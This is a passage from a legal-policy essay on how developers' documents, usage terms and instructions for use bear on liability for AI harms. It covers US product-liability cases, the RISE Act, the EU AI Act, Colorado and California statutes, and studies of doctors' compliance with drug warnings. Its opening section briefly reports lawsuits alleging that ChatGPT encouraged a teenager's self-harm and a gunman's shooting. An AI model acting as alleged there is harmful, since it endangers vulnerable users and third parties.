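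Unforeseeable use matters most among the five kinds of use in OpenAI's answer. Product law distinguishes it from foreseeable misuse, which goes against the instructions but which the manufacturer could reasonably have expected. If people predictably stand on the top step of a ladder, the maker has to account for that in its design and warnings, even if it tells them not to on a label. In California, a manufacturer that relies on misuse as a complete defence generally has to prove that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable.

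OpenAI's own terms make it harder to prove that a misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that bans a use has evidently thought of it. Judge Miller made this argument about a warning label in *McLaughlin*, an Ohio case about a machine whose door a user had managed to open. The law firm Porter Wright (2018) reports that the majority accepted the misuse defence, relying partly on testimony that the company knew of no similar incidents. Miller thought this was the wrong test. He wrote that the label itself suggested the manufacturer had foreseen the misuse, even if it had not understood exactly how someone might open the door. He still ruled against the user, because the user had knowingly taken the risk.

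Miller's reasoning seems right about OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm. The ban shows that the company foresaw that some users would raise the subject. It doesn't establish that OpenAI could have foreseen every way a long conversation might develop, or settle whether the safeguards were adequate. The age rule raises a similar difficulty, since a company that requires parental consent presumably expects some teenagers to try to use the product without it. If OpenAI relied on the terms as a contract, the family could answer that California usually lets minors cancel their contracts.

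Instructions sometimes defeat a user's claim, even when the misuse was foreseeable. In *Hood v. Ryobi*, which Open Casebook reprints, Hood removed the blade guards from a saw despite warnings against doing so, and the blade came off and injured him. Another customer had sued Ryobi over a similar accident in the 1980s, so the company had reason to expect such misuse. The trial court still ruled for Ryobi because its warnings were adequate, and a federal appeals court affirmed. But Ryobi had put warnings on the saw, and Hood had altered it. The Raines allege that the harm came from ChatGPT's own replies, and a ban in the terms of use is much less visible than a warning beside a blade.

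The argument changes again when the injured person is not the user. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the gunman breached OpenAI's terms, that could support the argument that he was to blame, but it could not take away another person's rights.

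The rulings reported so far in the Raine litigation concern how to organise it and do not address the misuse defence. The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the family's case with other California suits against OpenAI. The petition covered twelve wrongful death suits, which the judge paused until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the new judge that there could soon be 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four co-lead counsel and a six-member committee to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The growing number of suits is not itself evidence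 of what OpenAI could have foreseen in early 2025, just as a later engineering standard cannot prove earlier knowledge.

### A deployer that ignored a written limit

The AI proposal mainly concerns a different kind of case, in which an outsider sues a deployer and relies on the supplier's document. A close example from AI is Robert Williams's suit against the city of Detroit. In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop there, and the Michigan State Police ran an image from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photo as a possible match. The report sent to Detroit's police stated that the match was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not give them probable cause to arrest anyone.

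A detective then showed a security contractor a line-up that included the photo. The contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested Williams, who had not stolen anything, at home in front of his family. In June 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on facial recognition results alone.

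The warning in that report was unusually good because it named a specific act that the result could not justify and reached the police with the result. The parties settled, so no court decided how much weight the warning deserved. Because Williams had sued mainly for civil rights violations, the central question was whether the police had probable cause. The warning was useful as evidence that they had notice of the software's limits, but it did not define what the law required of them. It also came from the agency that ran the search, not the company that made the software. In the Iowa case about the vacuum device, the manufacturer did write the warning, but the court excluded it.

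A patient suing the clinic network might have a stronger case by relying on the network's own rules. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a truck reversed without a working alarm, which the trucking company's safety manual required, and killed a police officer who was directing traffic. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the company's conviction for homicide by negligent driving and held that the jury could consider the breach of the manual as evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu cite the decision for the point that a business's departure from its own safety practice can count against it when the departure increases the risk.

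If the clinic network had copied the developer's review rule into its own night-shift procedures, the patient could cite those procedures without relying on the developer's opinion. She could show that the network itself had considered a nurse's review necessary and then dropped it. The network might answer that it had since found the review unnecessary, but it would need some evidence for that. A drawback of allowing such evidence is that a business that expects its manual to appear in court has a reason to keep it vague.

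### A licence that left diagnosis to the clinic

In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a clinic screened Joshua Sampson, who had a family history of heart problems, with a programme it licensed from HeartWise Health Systems. The licence made the clinic responsible for diagnosis. The clinic told Sampson that his results were normal, and he died some weeks later. His estate sued, and in 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a judgment for HeartWise that was entered without a trial.

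A clause like that is common, but its legal effect is limited. It could not reduce the care anyone owed to Sampson, who had not agreed to it, but it could help show what each company had undertaken to do. A supplier that provides a tool and leaves the medical judgment to a doctor has a better argument that it never took on a doctor's duties. The clinic accepted responsibility for diagnosis, so it would have difficulty arguing that it expected the supplier to do it.

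The clause "The customer is responsible for all medical decisions" contains no precaution that a clinic could skip, so a presumption based on departures from instructions could not apply. The same is true of most disclaimers that a product is "not for diagnosis". They assign blame if something goes wrong, whereas the human-review rule requires the deployer to act. Courts applying the proposal would have to distinguish the two, although developers often put them in the same document.

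A disclaimer is less persuasive when it contradicts what the product visibly does. If a company sells clinics software that answers patients' questions about symptoms, a term saying the software is not for diagnosis will persuade few jurors that nobody was meant to rely on the answers. A narrower warning would be more credible, such as one stating that the software cannot detect internal bleeding and that staff must call any patient who reports black stools. It would also give the patient a specific failure to prove if the clinic ignored it.

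### Tesla and the distracted driver

A manufacturer can have to pay damages even when the user disobeyed a clear instruction. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

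Tesla instructed drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. McGee, the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, did neither, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted Autopilot too much, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to do so and had let them turn it on where it wasn't designed to work.

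In August 2025 a federal jury found that a defect in the car's design and Tesla's failure to warn had both contributed to the harm. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Under Florida's comparative fault rule, each party normally pays only its percentage of the compensation, so Tesla's share of the $129 million award was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter and do not depend on the percentages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

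Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, leaving any further challenge to the federal appeals court. One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and most lawsuits over Autopilot have ended in other ways, so these percentages can't be assumed to be typical. But the reasoning behind them is ordinary product law. Drivers who use a system that steers for them will sometimes look away, and a manufacturer that can foresee this may have to do more than tell them not to.

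Ohio divided responsibility differently in the hammer case. The hammer had a sticker telling users to wear safety goggles because "tools or struck objects may chip". Eastman was not wearing his because rain and mud had made them impossible to see through, and the jury found him 35% negligent. But it also found that the hammer had a manufacturing defect. Under the Ohio law the court applied, a user's carelessness did not reduce an award for strict product liability (liability for a defect whether or not the maker was careless), so the trial court entered judgment for the full $986,300. The appeal court removed the $426,000 for future lost earnings because the evidence for it was too weak, not because he had failed to wear goggles.

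The sticker's wording also mattered, because the warning Eastman disregarded was about chips, but the whole claw had come off. Stanley's own manager of product support testified that he would not expect users to anticipate that. The court rejected Stanley's argument that Eastman had accepted the risk, because nothing suggested that he knew about the crack in his hammer.

For the woman with the stomach pain, comparative fault would bring the developer back into a dispute that the proposal treats as mainly about the clinic network. Suppose her losses come to $1 million and she also sues the developer, arguing that it should have built the model to refer possible bleeding to a person. A jury might put 60% of the fault on the network, 30% on the developer, and 10% on her for waiting until morning. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she would collect $600,000 from the network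 and $300,000 from the developer. Other states let her recover the whole $900,000 from either defendant in at least some cases, which matters a great deal if the network is insolvent.

A presumption of negligence would help her establish that the network was at fault, but it would not determine the network's percentage of fault. The developer could also use the presumption. Its lawyers could tell the jury that the network had broken a written safety rule, that the law treats this as a sign of carelessness, and that the network should therefore bear more of the blame. She would gain nothing from that, and would lose money if the network could not pay its share. If the contract also made the network cover the developer's losses, as Anthropic's terms do, the network might end up owing the developer the $300,000 as well. Courts often require very clear wording before they let a company pass on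 the cost of its own negligence, and the network would argue that the terms were not clear enough.

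## Statutes and bills that give AI documents legal force

A legislature could settle much of this in advance. It could void the contract term that might leave the clinic network owing the developer $300,000. It could also make following a developer's documents a legal duty, so that ignoring them might count as negligence per se. Lawmakers have started to write AI documents into statutes and bills, but mostly to set developers' duties. The European Union has gone furthest towards binding deployers, and its rule will not apply before December 2027.

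### The RISE Act

On 12 June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a U.S. senator from Wyoming, introduced a bill called the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act for short. The bill would give AI developers a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions, mostly about publishing documents.

Section 3 defines a model card as a public technical document covering training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The developer must write it "consistent with industry standards" and at least as rigorously as its peers do. This benchmark lets industry custom set the legal standard, which Learned Hand refused to do in *The T.J. Hooper*, so a careless card would qualify if the industry's cards were generally careless. A leading developer would presumably have to match other leading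 developers, whose documents are much fuller than the average card on Hugging Face.

The developer must also publish a model specification, the set of instructions that shape the model's behaviour for all users. It includes the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before anyone types a question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's outputs. The developer may redact trade secrets that are unrelated to safety if it gives a written reason for each redaction. It must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous documentation" of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate domains of use. This documentation is the closest of the required disclosures to a package insert, because the developer has to write it for the people who will use the product.

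Under section 4(a), a developer that meets these conditions is immune from civil liability for the product's errors when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. A learned professional is a licensed individual, such as a doctor or lawyer, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. "Error" includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm. The immunity therefore covers the foreseeable harm that an ordinary negligence claim against the developer would address.

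Section 4(b) withholds immunity for recklessness and wilful misconduct, but not for negligence. If a developer never thought to test its model on messages about bleeding, it would still be immune, even though a patient could call that negligent. If the developer's testers had found that the model often missed bleeding, and the developer released it without telling doctors, the patient could argue that the developer was reckless. The developer would also have failed to document a known limitation.

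The duty to update in section 4(c) is weaker than it sounds. A developer loses the shield under this clause only if it fails to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure, and that omission causes harm after the deadline. VentureBeat (2025) left out the second condition when it reported that a developer who missed the deadline would lose the shield. A patient injured on day 20 could not rely on the clause. Nor could a patient whose doctor never read the card, since an update would not have changed what the doctor did. Thirty days is also a long time when a developer may replace its model after about ten weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

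Section 4(d) deals with preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Negligence and product liability are mainly state law, so without this clause the immunity would block few claims. Claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use would survive.

The bill contains no rule on the liability of a professional who ignores a model card. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis described the bill as clarifying that professionals "retain the legal duty to exercise due diligence, verify the system's outputs", but no operative clause does this. One of the opening findings mentions professionals' obligation to understand their tools, though findings do not create duties. A doctor who disregarded a model card would face her state's existing malpractice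 law. In Minnesota she might have to explain why she disregarded it, while in Iowa the jury might never see the card.

Suppose the clinic network had kept its nurse on the night shift, and she had approved the reply about indigestion after a glance. The developer would be immune if it had met the conditions. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share and jurors may assign a share to an immune party, the patient would lose the $300,000 that the developer owed her in the earlier example. The immunity would not make her case against the network any easier to prove.

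In the original story, the network had taken the nurse off the shift. No licensed individual was using the model when it answered the patient, so the immunity would probably not apply. The developer's protection would depend on its customer's staffing, which would at least give the developer a reason to insist on human review.

Supporters see the bill as a fair exchange in which developers get protection from liability in return for transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose team advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed it. VentureBeat reports that he had three reservations: a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret, 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and companies might redact too much. The first seems the most serious, because the developers with the most to hide would have the best reason to opt out. None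 of these reservations is about injured clients, who would have better-informed doctors but one fewer defendant to sue. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has drafted a rival bill, objects to shifting any liability onto deployers, because deployers have limited ability to test a model or make it safer.

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* places it in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill's proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

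### Instructions for use in the EU's AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act directly requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to use them according to their instructions. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Deployers must also monitor how the system works, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs, which would be useful to a patient's lawyer, for at least six months.

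The Act also regulates what the instructions contain. The company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, has to write them. Under Article 13, reproduced on the data-protection site RGPD, they must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. Their required contents include:

- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, and circumstances that could reduce it
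- known or foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
- its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- the measures for human oversight

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, a law firm's copy of the explanatory text, explains that deployers need this information to meet their own obligations. The list covers all four elements that Minnesota looked for in a drug manufacturer's recommendations. A 200-page system card would be hard to call concise, and Anthropic's usage policy would not be complete because it leaves out test results.

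Article 26 is stricter than the American proposal in one respect. If a clinic network dropped a required reviewer after a careful trial, it could use the trial to explain its decision to an American jury. Under Article 26, the trial might reduce a fine, but the network would still have failed to follow the provider's instructions. Deployers do keep some freedom to organise their own staff when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

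If a deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A network that noticed its approved triage tool missing cases of internal bleeding could not keep using it merely because the instructions allowed it.

Breaking Article 26 of the EU AI Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Act does not give injured people a right to compensation, so they would have to sue under national law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a statute meant to protect others must compensate the people it protects, which resembles negligence per se. Courts have not yet decided whether Article 26 is such a statute.

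The clinic's tool might be high-risk under Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems, and Annex I covers medical devices, which may include software that interprets symptoms. A tool that only answered questions about appointments would probably fall outside both.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. A system lawfully on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the underlying model could count as such a change, so a deployer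 might not keep this exemption for long.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

A European deployer that changes an AI system's intended purpose can take on the provider's duties, unlike an American doctor who prescribes a drug off-label. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary, this happens if the change makes the system high-risk. A deployer can also take on these duties by rebranding or substantially modifying a system. If a clinic network turned a general office assistant into an emergency triage tool, the network would have to test the tool, have its conformity assessed and write its own instructions for use. The company that first sold the assistant would no longer be the provider of that system.

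The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must then help by supplying technical documentation, giving access for testing, and telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". It can be fined if it doesn't. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms can excuse it from telling the clinic network what it knows about the system's failures.

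The network might be able to get the information another way. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access that the provider needs. It is unclear how that duty fits with the exemption. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

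### The presumption that Europe withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have given instructions for use a role in compensation claims. Its Article 4 contained a rebuttable presumption of causation. The American proposal, to which it is sometimes compared, also contains a rebuttable presumption, but of breach. A clinic could, for example, breach its duty of care by removing a nurse without causing the patient's harm, if the nurse would have missed the bleeding anyway.

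Under Article 4, a court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if three conditions were met:

1. The claimant proved a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage. Against the deployer of a high-risk system, she could do this by showing that it had not used or monitored the system according to the instructions.
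2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output had caused her damage.

The deployer could rebut the presumption. It could also prevent a court from applying the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.

On a literal reading, the woman with internal bleeding would not have met the second condition, because taking the nurse off the shift affected only whether anyone stopped the reply from going out, not what the model wrote. She would still have needed a medical expert to testify that a nurse would have sent her to hospital. The presumption was better suited to departures that change the output. If a hospital entered blood results in the wrong units, contrary to the instructions, a court could sensibly presume that the mistake had affected the model's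 answer.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did. EU law now contains no general presumption of breach or causation against a deployer that ignores an AI system's instructions.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive is now law. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to products sold earlier. The new directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless.

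Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its labelling and instructions along with its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's explanatory text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer breaks mandatory safety rules or refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

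Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person also does not shrink when a third party's conduct contributed to the injury along with a defect. If a court found the clinic's AI model defective, the developer could not reduce the patient's award by proving that its customer, the network, had skipped a required review, though it might recover some of the money from the network later. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the same proof could cost the patient a great deal.

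An ordinary deployer is not a manufacturer under the directive, but a business that substantially modifies a product can become one. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who becomes a new provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act should also count as a manufacturer, so that both laws use the same test. In their view, the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that come solely from how someone else uses the model. One exception is a developer that failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. Under this approach, good documents would protect a developer, but a deployer would not become liable merely by departing from them.

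### Colorado

Colorado's first AI law also contained a presumption, but one that favoured companies that complied. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. In a case brought by the attorney general, a company that had met the act's other duties would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care.

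That act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists the duty of care among the obligations that legislators removed.

The new act covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care or public services. A developer must give deployers a statement of the intended uses and the known harmful or inappropriate ones. It must also describe known limitations and circumstances in which nobody should use the system, and provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review. The act does not require deployers to follow these instructions. The developer must tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time and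 keep records of versions and notices for at least three years, which would help a court establish which text was current on the day of a decision.

A deployer's departure from the developer's intended or documented uses matters mainly in discrimination lawsuits. Under Colorado's SB 189, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". For example, a letting agency might buy software for sorting repair requests, use it to rank prospective tenants, and turn people away because of their ethnicity. If the developer had never offered the software to rank tenants, only the agency would be liable for the discrimination. A law firm's summary on Mondaq, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, calls uses outside these limits "off-label deployer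 uses".

Because that list uses "or", a narrow statement of intended use would not protect the developer if its sales staff had recommended the software for choosing tenants. The FDA similarly looks at a drug company's advertising as well as its stated intended use.

Colorado also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. However, a developer that has supplied the required documents can enforce such a term if the deployer used the system for a purpose the developer never offered it for. The act does not affect indemnities for other claims, so it would not cancel any debt the clinic network may owe its developer.

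A usage policy can determine whether the act covers a chatbot. Software that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language is exempt if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for one of these important decisions, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. If the letting agency configured such a chatbot to rank tenants despite the policy, the exemption would probably not apply.

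The act is more precise than Anthropic's policy about human review. For a review to be "meaningful", the reviewer must have training and authority, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". A nurse who approved every draft at a glance would not meet that definition. Consumers can ask for this review after an adverse decision, but only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

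None of this would help the clinic's patient much. Health-care providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act, and its rules on sharing fault concern discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The act preserves existing claims, so the patient could still sue for negligence.

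Colorado's replacement for its AI Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a court has stayed enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days to file that request after the state finishes writing its rules. Deployers may therefore have duties in January that nobody can yet enforce.

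### Disclosure rules in California and in health software

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose information about their models but imposes no duties on deployers. Since 1 January 2026, developers releasing a new frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) have had to publish the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. They may do so in a model card or system card. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. The act sets no standard for how specific the intended uses must be, so a description as broad as "general business tasks" might be enough.

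The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they face the same penalties if they do not follow it. California has therefore given one kind of AI document legal force against the company that wrote it, but a deployer that ignores a published restriction does not violate SB 53.

The federal health-IT rule came closer to requiring a package insert for clinical AI. Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for electronic health record software have had to let users see 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supply. These include the intended use, uses the developer cautions against, and how the developer tested the tool's validity and fairness. The rule doesn't oblige doctors to read any of it. In December 2025 the federal office responsible for health IT proposed to remove these requirements, which it called "model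 card" requirements, as part of a wider plan to make certification less burdensome. Repeal wouldn't change malpractice law, but patients could lose a document to cite in malpractice suits.

### A model bill against developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* starts from the premise that developers are best placed to prevent harm, and that their contracts shift liability to businesses with little ability to test the model. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer.

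A developer could escape manufacturer status only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The developer must also have been unable to reasonably foresee the alteration. Ordinary fine-tuning would not qualify, and neither would "deployment within parameters contemplated by the frontier AI developer's documentation". Deployment outside those parameters would not necessarily count as an alteration. For example, if a clinic network removed its nurse, the developer would remain the manufacturer because the model would be unchanged.

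To decide whether the model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer had documented its known limitations, remaining risks and intended operating conditions in a form that deployers could use. Inadequate warnings could make the model defective. The court would also consider whether people could realistically exercise control, so a developer could not rely on a review step that required, for example, one nurse to check two hundred replies an hour.

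If the model was defective, the injured person could recover full compensation from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The defendants would then divide the cost, partly according to what each knew or could have known about the model's risks. A published warning could therefore increase the clinic network's share. The bill would void any contract term that made the network cover the developer's liability under the bill, including the term that might shift the $300,000 back to the network.

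This is almost the reverse of the RISE Act, under which good documents would keep a developer out of many lawsuits. Neither bill would make it easier to prove that a deployer was negligent for ignoring the documents.

| Document | Whom the rule binds | Effect of departing from the document |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, specification and professional guidance under the RISE Act (still a bill) | Developers that want immunity must publish them | No stated effect on a professional who ignores them |
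| Instructions for use under the AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers of high-risk systems must follow them | Fines; compensation depends on national law |
| Instructions for use under the AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Would have counted as fault and could have led a court to presume that the fault affected the output |
| Instructions and warnings under the Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers | Foreseeable misuse does not excuse a defect; a deployer's fault does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person |
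| Developer's documentation under Colorado's 2026 act (from January 2027) | Developers must supply it | The developer avoids liability for discrimination if it had not offered the system for that use in any other way; the deployer remains liable |
| Statement of uses and restrictions under SB 53 | Frontier developers must publish it | None for the deployer under the act |
| Model information under the federal health-IT rule (repeal proposed) | Companies with certified software must supply it | None for the doctor under the rule |
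| Developer's documentation under the Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers | The developer remains liable for a defect unless someone substantially altered the model and caused the harm |

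## Whether users follow labels and warnings

These rules can protect people only if somebody reads what the developer writes and acts on it. Drug labels provide the best evidence of how often that happens, because researchers can compare a label's instructions with records of what doctors prescribed and which tests they ordered. Compliance is mostly poor, although it depends a good deal on what doctors have to do.

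### Cisapride and troglitazone

Cisapride was a popular heartburn drug that could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances. Patients were at risk if they had certain other illnesses or took certain other drugs, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, according to *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's health research agency. In June 1998 the FDA added these dangers to the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about them.

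*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared use of the drug in the year before the warning and the year after. It used records from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes), covering 24,840 cisapride users in the first year and 22,459 in the second. The drug was contraindicated for 26%, 30% and 60% of users at the three sites in the first year, and for 24%, 28% and 58% in the second. There was only minor improvement even among patients who started cisapride after the warning, so doctors' reluctance to take patients off a drug that seemed to be working cannot be the main explanation for the small change.

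Pharmacy records suggest that warnings had more effect. At a large New England health insurer, the share of cisapride prescriptions that pharmacies filled on the same day as a prohibited drug fell by 66% after June 1998. *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000), which had a co-author from the manufacturer, found a 30% fall in overlapping prescriptions. Both analyses counted only dangerous combinations of drugs, whereas Smalley and colleagues also counted patients' illnesses, which a pharmacist usually can't see. The 1998 campaign also alerted the organisations that supply pharmacies with dispensing information. An October 1995 letter to doctors, sent without such an alert, had no discernible effect at the New England insurer. Pharmacists' checks may therefore have had more effect than the warning to doctors, though the 1998 warning also received a lot of media coverage.

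Parke Davis, which had sold Helen Mulder's chloromycetin, later sold troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver. Its label again included instructions for doctors to run blood tests, which the FDA made stricter in four steps. Graham and colleagues (2001) followed about 7,600 patients through these changes. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills News reported their finding that the share of patients who had liver tests before treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%, but fewer than 5% had all the recommended tests. The drug left the market in March 2000, after reports of 90 cases of liver failure.

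Under Minnesota's rule, almost any doctor whose patient suffered liver failure on troglitazone would have had to explain why the tests weren't done. Learned Hand might have approved, since he thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt precautions. But a doctor could have answered that nearly every colleague skipped the tests too, and in many states that defense carries great weight in a malpractice case.

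Doctors sometimes follow one drug's label more closely than another's. *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003) found that, at a veterans' hospital, 6% of patients on troglitazone had complete follow-up testing, compared with 54% of those on rosiglitazone, a newer drug of the same type. Rosiglitazone's label called for less frequent tests, and doctors had probably learned from what happened with troglitazone.

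Making the tests compulsory does not guarantee that they are done either. Bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, came with a safety programme that required monthly liver tests. *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing* covers the insurance claims of 742 patients. A third had a test with at least 90% of their refills, but 29.3% had one with fewer than half. Some patients may have had tests that did not generate a claim.

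### Boxed warnings in outpatient care

Karen Lasser of Harvard Medical School led a study of boxed warnings at 51 outpatient practices around Boston. Of 324,548 patients who received a prescription in 2002, 2,354 (0.7%) received one that breached a boxed warning. The rate was about 7% among patients who took a drug with such a warning, who numbered 33,778 according to California Healthline's *Doctors Prescribe Treatments Despite Blackbox Warnings*.

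*Physicians May Overlook Black-Box Warnings* (Psychiatric News, 2006) reports that 74% of the breaches involved laboratory monitoring that doctors had not adequately completed. Another 17% involved a disease that ruled out the drug, and the rest involved a dangerous combination of drugs. Nearly 70% of patients on lithium did not have their blood levels checked every two months, as the warning advised. Some of those doctors may have had good reasons, since psychiatrists often test stable patients less frequently.

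Wagner and colleagues (2005) found a similar pattern at ten American health plans. AHRQ's *Physician compliance with medication black box warnings is mixed* reports that patients missed the recommended first laboratory test for nearly half of 74,666 new prescriptions and went without routine monitoring for 13% of 51,560 continuing prescriptions. Yet the researchers found few cases of pregnant women receiving drugs absolutely contraindicated in pregnancy. A doctor can obey that prohibition with a single decision, whereas monitoring requires someone to remember a test, order it and get the patient to attend.

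These rates are far below Blankart and Lichtenberg's figure for contraindicated prescriptions, mainly because their study counted every contraindication listed for a drug. To judge whether a departure was unusual, a court would first have to decide which instructions to count.

Lasser and colleagues also reviewed a sample of medical records and found that fewer than 1% of patients whose doctors had breached a warning suffered an adverse event as a result. They confirmed four such events, three of them serious, and found another 92 possible ones. Even if some harm went unrecorded, most breaches of boxed warnings evidently did no detectable damage. That is compatible with a presumption of negligence, which would apply only after an injury, but it weakens the argument that a breach is itself a sign of danger. Eguale's Quebec study similarly found little extra harm from off-label prescriptions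 backed by strong evidence.

### Evidence from reviews

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviews 49 studies covering sixteen drugs or drug classes. Dusetzina and her colleagues, who published the full review the following year, grouped the warnings by what the FDA had asked doctors to do.

| Instruction | Typical response |
|---|---|
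| Monitor patients with tests or check-ups | No large or lasting increase in monitoring |
| Do not prescribe two drugs together | A gradual fall, usually over more than a year or after repeated warnings |
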